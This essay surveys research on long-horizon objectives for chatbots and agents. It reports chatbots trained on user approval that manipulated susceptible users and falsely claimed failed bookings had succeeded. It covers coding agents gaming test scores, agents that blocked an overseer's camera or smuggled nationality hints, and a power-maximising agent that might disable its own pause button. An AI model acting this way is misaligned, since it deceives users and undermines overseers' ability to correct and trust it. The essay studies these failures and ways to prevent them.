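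In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. On a separate test, the trained chatbot correctly asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also asked for clarification more often when it didn't need to, and its share of direct answers to clear questions fell from 90% to 72%.

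Like the survival reward in sepsis, a reward for the whole conversation doesn't show which step made the difference. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) observes that good questions, errors and later repairs all get the same credit. It proposes using the user's next message as evidence about the step before it, since the user may approve, reject or correct what the chatbot did. For emotional conversations, *EIBench* (2026) simulates a user whose emotional state changes after each reply. Training rewards replies that leave the user less upset or more willing to engage, as well as a good final state. This gives much more frequent feedback, but being less upset after a reply is an immediate metric that flattery might also improve.

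Training a chatbot on longer conversations doesn't fix a faulty reward measure. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling chatbot trained with a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, while the chatbot's score on a separate test of mental health support peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. The researchers then trained the chatbot on conversations of several turns with a simulated user, but the problem still occurred.

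A second language model helped by looking for suspicious patterns during training and writing penalties for them. With these penalties, the chatbot finished with a score of 3.80. The method catches only what the second model recognises as undesirable, and the result is still a test score rather than evidence about patients.

The rewards for both CollabLLM and the counselling chatbot covered only a single conversation. Under such a reward, a student who finishes an essay quickly with an assistant's help counts as a success, even if she can't write the next one alone.

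### The case for a longer horizon and the objections

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by researchers at Google, argues that training on immediate ratings captures saved effort, comfort and confidence, which users notice at once. Possible harm to their skills, relationships, emotional resilience and trust in their own judgement appears later. The paper cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise. It also cites evidence of lasting benefits, such as less chronic loneliness among users of AI companions who already had moderate social networks, and it doesn't attribute every harm to training methods.

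*Position* suggests three signals that developers could train on, from least to most expensive. The first scores single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from agreement. Somebody would have to check that these features lead to better outcomes, and the counselling experiment shows how easily a chatbot can exploit experts' preferences. The second uses a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its first part, which is in effect a surrogate index. The third compares whole conversations by what people later report, such as less regret or greater clarity.

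Slow feedback is a serious obstacle to the last of these. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a user the company followed for six months would have talked to three or four versions. To attribute an outcome to one version, OpenAI would have to keep a randomly chosen group of users on it. The feedback would also be sparse. In the four-week trial, participants exchanged about 300 messages each, and a system that learned from their final answers would get one set of results per participant for all those messages.

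Privacy and cost limit how much a company can collect. To learn whether advice about a marriage worked, for example, it has to ask about the marriage. *Position* accepts that follow-up could turn into surveillance and proposes asking only volunteers, and only for the minimum information needed. People who volunteer may fare differently from those who don't, so a company that follows this proposal will know less about everyone else.

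People disagree about the measures, and a chatbot that acts on one view of a good life could be called paternalistic. *Position* responds to this concern by making its mode opt-in and letting users override it. This protects people's freedom to choose but may not reach those who need the mode most. Someone who enjoys a flattering chatbot has little reason to opt in, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone in October 2025 because users missed it.

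These objections apply most strongly to training on long-term outcomes. *Position* recommends using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. A developer could start by asking volunteers a few weeks after its A/B tests what they did with the advice and whether they regret it. The developer of a homework tool could test students without the chatbot, as the Turkish school did.

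## Agents that act over long horizons and how they differ from advisers

A chatbot's user can ignore its advice, but an agent carries out its own decisions, such as booking a flight, running a program or ordering a household's food every week. Its early actions change what its later ones can achieve, so it can do work that no single answer could. But the longer the horizon an agent optimises over, the more ways it has to raise a measure of welfare without making anyone better off. It may change the people who answer a welfare survey, or interfere with the instruments that record the results.

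A system has an influence incentive when it can do better on its objective by changing the people whose responses or welfare the designers measure. The incentive comes from the objective and the situation, so it can exist even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone.

### An assistant that lowers a user's standards

Suppose an assistant plans a man's meals for two months, and its reward each month is his rating out of ten. It can plan good meals, which he rates 6 each month, or it can plan poor ones and spend the first month persuading him that good food isn't worth the trouble. He rates the poor meals 4 in the first month, but by the second he expects so little that he rates the same meals 9.

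| What the assistant does | Month 1 | Month 2 | Total | Total by his original standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans good meals | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Lowers his standards | 4 | 9 | 13 | 8 |

Suppose an assistant that plans a man's meals earns 6 points a month for planning good ones. If it lowers his standards instead, it earns 4 points in the first month and 9 in each later month. An assistant that looked only one month ahead would plan good meals. One that looked two months ahead, with a discount factor of γ, would earn more by lowering his standards if 4 + 9γ > 6 + 6γ, which means that γ must be above two-thirds. Over a year without discounting, lowering his standards earns 103 points instead of 72.

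Measuring more carefully wouldn't help, because the man sincerely means the 9. A yearly life-satisfaction survey has the same weakness. Persuasion doesn't change an objective outcome such as blood pressure, but an agent that manages his health records might raise its score by choosing when he takes the reading.

Some influence is welcome. An assistant that taught the man to cook would also change what he enjoys. So even if a system has an influence incentive, meaning that it gains from changing someone, the change may not be bad for them.

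### Whose preferences count when they change

Standard reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function to evaluate everything that happens. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change both the world and θ. One version of the person may therefore judge an event good while another judges it bad, so the designer must choose which version's evaluation counts at each step.

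In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he dislikes them and values seeing one at −100 points. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at +100 points. None of the three obvious choices works well.

| Whose evaluation counts | Why a designer might choose it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment (current preferences) | He is the one living through that moment | If the horizon is three steps or more, the system does best by converting him |
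| Bob's at the end (final preferences) | People often judge better in hindsight | Even a one-step system gains by converting him, because only the converted Bob's view counts |
| Bob's at the start (initial preferences) | Changing him can't change the standard | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and draws him back if he loses interest |

Existing methods make these choices implicitly. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks relies on current preferences. RLHF is closer to final preferences, because annotators judge a reply after it has affected them. A developer who learns a user's preferences once and then optimises for them over many conversations relies on initial preferences.

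Serving a person's initial preferences can even create an incentive to change that person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates his life. The system keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition, even though he has changed.

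Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with having no system. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps, and leaves more time for influence to increase reward. But it can also reveal harms that a short horizon misses, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

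Suppose a system that maximises current preferences can change a person once, permanently and with certainty. Carroll and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, making the change is optimal if the average reward the system can then earn per step is higher than the best it could earn without the change. The meal assistant meets this condition because it can earn 9 a month after lowering the man's standards and only 6 otherwise.

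A more cautious objective would let the system act only if every version of the person it could bring about rates its behaviour at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, this rules out every policy except doing nothing, and the same may be true wherever a person's possible future selves disagree strongly. The rule also requires a definition of inaction, which is hard to give for a service that someone already uses every day.

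The examples are small and their numbers invented, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often. Designers in these examples also know exactly how people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the choice remains difficult even with perfect information. They add that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. A child who hates piano practice and later loves to play could fit Bob's numbers. Since no formula separates teaching from manipulation here, somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and the people affected have a strong claim to be the ones who decide.

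### What chatbots learned from users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether such incentives affect what a language model learns. They repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal that OpenAI added to its training before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Other language models played the users in conversations about emotional support, travel bookings, risky decisions and political questions.

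The main model already had safety training and rarely behaved badly at first. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage self-destructive wishes and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because the simulated users rewarded it for this.

The researchers then changed the emotional support conversations so that only 2% of users were susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them, and it encouraged them in harmful behaviour while giving appropriate answers to nearly everyone else. This earned more approval than treating all users alike, so training produced a form of personalisation that exploited the minority.

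Standard tests may miss this kind of harm if their prompts give no sign that the user is susceptible. Williams and colleagues ran published tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, and its scores did not differ from the original model's.

The remedies tested were unreliable. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on the published tests but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in the emotional support conversations. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling.

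When a trained model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but it shows that a system's stated concern for welfare is poor evidence that its objective tracks welfare.

No real people took part, and the simulated users may have been easier to exploit than most humans. The result matters mainly because it shows how few susceptible users are needed for a model to learn manipulation, not how common such users are. The experiments also covered only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The study therefore shows that a short horizon is not enough to prevent manipulation, but it doesn't confirm that longer horizons make it worse.

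### Agents that game their scores

Evidence from 2026 on longer tasks mostly concerns instruments, because researchers give agents software tasks and score them with automatic tests. The usual term is again reward hacking, used broadly to mean scoring well in a way the designers didn't want.

*SpecBench* (2026) finds that reward hacking by coding agents becomes more severe as the programs they write get larger. More capable models do it less but still do it. All the models score nearly the same on the validation tests, so a developer who saw only those scores couldn't tell a genuine solution from a hacked one.

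*SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 20 very long software tasks and found at least one attempt to game the scoring in 15 of them. An agent that works for hours has time to inspect files and tests, and some attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more. The attempts used between 5% and 45% as much text as honest work on the same task, and none earned any reward.

This is weaker evidence about horizons than it may seem, because larger programs have more interacting parts as well as taking more steps, and *SpecBench* attributes the trend mainly to those parts. Both studies also vary the length of the task, not the horizon over which developers trained the model. Encouragingly, every attempt to game the score in *SWE-Marathon* failed, which suggests that careful designers can protect a score. *BAITBENCH* (2026) instead plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and observes whether agents take them.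 Both approaches require someone to know what honest success looks like, and nobody has a hidden set of correct answers for a person's welfare a year from now.

### Single steps and an overseer's foresight

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes such behaviour partly to training that rewards only the final result, and recommends judging the steps as well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take this idea much further. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose actions differently:

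ordinary agent: maximise the reward now + the rewards it expects later

MONA agent: maximise the reward now + the overseer's approval of this action.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only through steps the overseer expects to be useful.

A MONA meal assistant would get 4 points in the first month for lowering the man's standards and 6 for planning good meals. The 9 points he would give in the second month wouldn't count towards the first month's reward, so lowering his standards would earn the higher reward only if the overseer approved of it. Single-step optimisation also helps with the confusion of means and ends, in which an agent stays at an intermediate goal to collect credit repeatedly. A MONA agent doesn't add up approvals over time,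 so it moves on whenever the overseer rates moving on more highly than staying.

The researchers compared the two methods on three tasks, using the same step-by-step feedback for both.

| Task | What the ordinary agent learned | What the MONA agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write code that passes them | To write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass | To write better code, as measured by separate tests |
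| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | To hint at nationality through the tone of the summary | To decide about as well as possible without nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | To block the camera and push in two boxes | To push in one box |

In the coding task, the MONA agent had a lower measured score than the ordinary one, even though its code was better.

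The tasks are demonstrations, built so that cheating would earn a higher reward. In the loan data, for example, nationality always predicted the correct decision. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined the published data for one version of the camera task. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs. The MONA agent cheated in none and did what the designers intended in 99.9%.

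Those figures come from runs with an overseer that had perfect foresight. Heath also replaced this overseer with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best such run, the agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It may have learned too little, because the run had only about 1,500 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original. The absence of cheating is also unimpressive by itself, since an agent that does almost nothing would avoid cheating too.

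Even when MONA works, it gives up good strategies that nobody understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert observers took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss in order to avoid bad strategies that nobody understands. A designer can compromise by letting the agent optimise over a few steps. In the camera task, this made up for an overseer's poor foresight, but with a long enough horizon the agent blocked the camera again.

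MONA also doesn't address harm that takes a single step, such as a flattering reply, so it wouldn't prevent much of what Williams and colleagues observed. The agent still gains from persuading the overseer that an action is a good idea. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time and to keep MONA for much more capable ones.

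Outcomes make better feedback when the system can affect them only in ways that people can see and accept. Liang and colleagues found that a shopping chatbot became more honest when raters saw a simulated outcome before judging it. Farquhar and colleagues, however, argue that outcomes are dangerous as feedback for agents. In the loan task, when they based approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model would then make, the hints about nationality returned because they improved that decision. These results are compatible because the loan agent could affect the next step through a channel that nobody was checking, whereas the chatbot couldn't change whether a television has 8K resolution.

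MONA in effect returns to short-term targets that experts define. The agent looks only one step ahead, and only the overseer considers long-term effects. Experts can all make the same mistake about those effects. In the 1980s, an overseer would have approved of giving heart patients the drugs that the CAST trial later found to be deadly. The overseer can still learn from trials like CAST, because MONA excludes only the outcomes of the agent's own actions. A surrogate index based on earlier experiments could therefore inform the approval. But if a company kept updating the index with the agent's own results, approval would gradually come to depend on those outcomes again.

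### Human power as the objective

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes an agent that maximises people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whatever goals they turn out to have. The agent does not learn people's preferences, which is meant to avoid the problem of those preferences changing.

The agent estimates p(g), the probability that a person would achieve goal g if they pursued it, for every goal on a broad list. In the version that Heitzig and Potham tested, the person's power is

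W = log₂ (the sum of p(g)² over all the goals).

Someone who can choose with certainty among four outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each choice works only half the time, the squared probabilities add up to 4 × 0.5² = 1, and the person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards the agent for making people's choices reliable.

To combine people's power, the agent starts from −(2^−W₁ + 2^−W₂ + …), where each W is one person's power in bits. Two people with 1 bit each give a total of −1. If the agent takes away one person's only choice, leaving them with 0 bits, the total falls below −1 however much power the other person gains. A further adjustment discourages the agent from trading power now against power later.

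Under this objective, the meal assistant gains nothing by lowering the man's standards, because doing so doesn't change his options. Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The test is a proof of concept with one simulated person, and it provides little evidence about how such an agent would behave among real people.

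Heitzig and Potham describe several possible side effects. The agent might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs help them achieve more. It might also disable its own pause button if it estimates that it is very helpful. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call such effects undesirable, since the agent would cause them only when they raise total human power. That defence is weak because it holds only if the formula captures everything that matters about power. Heitzig and Potham do guard against errors in the formula by having the agent favour better actions without always choosing the best one.

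A person can also have power without faring well. The woman who regrets her evenings with a video feed could put down her phone at any time, so an agent whose model of her ignores the habit will find nothing to improve. If the model includes the habit as an obstacle to her goals, the agent has a reason to weaken it, and the designers must again defend a judgement about which of her tendencies are really hers.

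### Advisers and agents compared

| | Adviser | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | A prediction, recommendation or answer | Any sequence of actions that its tools and permissions allow |
| Horizon | Usually one decision or conversation | Many steps, with early ones affecting later ones |
| Who bears the decision | A person, who can refuse | The system, with people checking some steps or only the result |
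| Comparable past cases | Often many | Few for any long sequence |
| Feedback delay | The outcome may come late, but it follows one decision | The outcome may come late, after many further actions |
| Influence | Through what people read and believe | Also through their surroundings, records and tests |

A hospital can list every output a risk score might give, but nobody can list everything an agent with access to email and a bank account might do. Zhou and colleagues warn that an agent judged on task success and efficiency may ignore whether an action is reversible or whether people consented to it. They want the actions the system can choose to include asking for confirmation and handing a decision to a human.

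A long horizon matters because it lets an agent take early actions that increase its own later reward. A system rewarded only for a single recommendation cannot do this, although it can still flatter the person it advises.

When a system only advises, the person making the decision can use information the system lacks, such as a symptom that nobody recorded. This protection is limited. At one hospital, doctors corrected little of the bias in a risk score. With an agent, people have to notice the problem and interrupt, and by then some actions may be irreversible.

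Designers can check a proxy against past cases, for example by comparing a risk score with the outcomes of thousands of similar patients. Long sequences of decisions are harder to check this way because they rarely have close precedents. This was already a problem for the system that advised on repeated doses for sepsis, and it gets worse if an agent finds strategies that no human has tried.

Advisers and agents both face a delay before long-term results are known, but an agent that manages someone's diet may take hundreds of actions before the first blood test. If its objective is wrong, it keeps acting on that objective in the meantime.

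An adviser can influence a measure only through people, while an agent may change the measuring instrument directly. People in organisations do this too. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system for managing police by crime statistics, where people tampered with the figures and others eventually found out. Clarke worries that such tampering would be harder to detect in machine-learning systems. Rohin Shah, a co-author of *MONA*, replied that these systems are easier to interpret than the humans they would replace. Clarke largely accepted this for individual workers but not for whole institutions.

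### Advisers that reach millions of people

The right to refuse protects individuals better than it protects a population. For example, when a navigation app fills a street with traffic, the residents get no chance to refuse. A feed that changes the opinion of one user in a thousand has little effect on most people, but with ten million users it changes 10,000 opinions.

An adviser can also acquire a long horizon through the company that runs it. If the company trains a chatbot on single replies but keeps whichever version brings more users back, the company and the chatbot together behave much like an agent that optimises return visits, even though the chatbot itself does not plan.

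Retraining has a similar effect when software learns from the results of its own advice, as predictive policing software does. Officers and their chiefs could refuse the advice, but Clarke argues that they have little reason to, because the software is cheap and helps departments meet their targets. A chief who took the time to correct its bias might see reported crime rise and lose the job. Shah questioned whether biased software would be worse than biased humans if it lowered crime and costs. Clarke conceded that it might not be, but pointed out that using it makes it harder to remove later, when such systems are more capable and their errors do more harm.

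A large platform therefore needs some of the checks that an agent would need, including a test for influence on its users. To approximate inaction, it could give a randomly chosen group a simple chronological feed for a year, then ask that group and users of the ranked feed to rate the same posts. If users of the ranked feed rate the posts higher, the feed has changed their standards, and the company can't take a rise in their satisfaction as proof that it serves them better.
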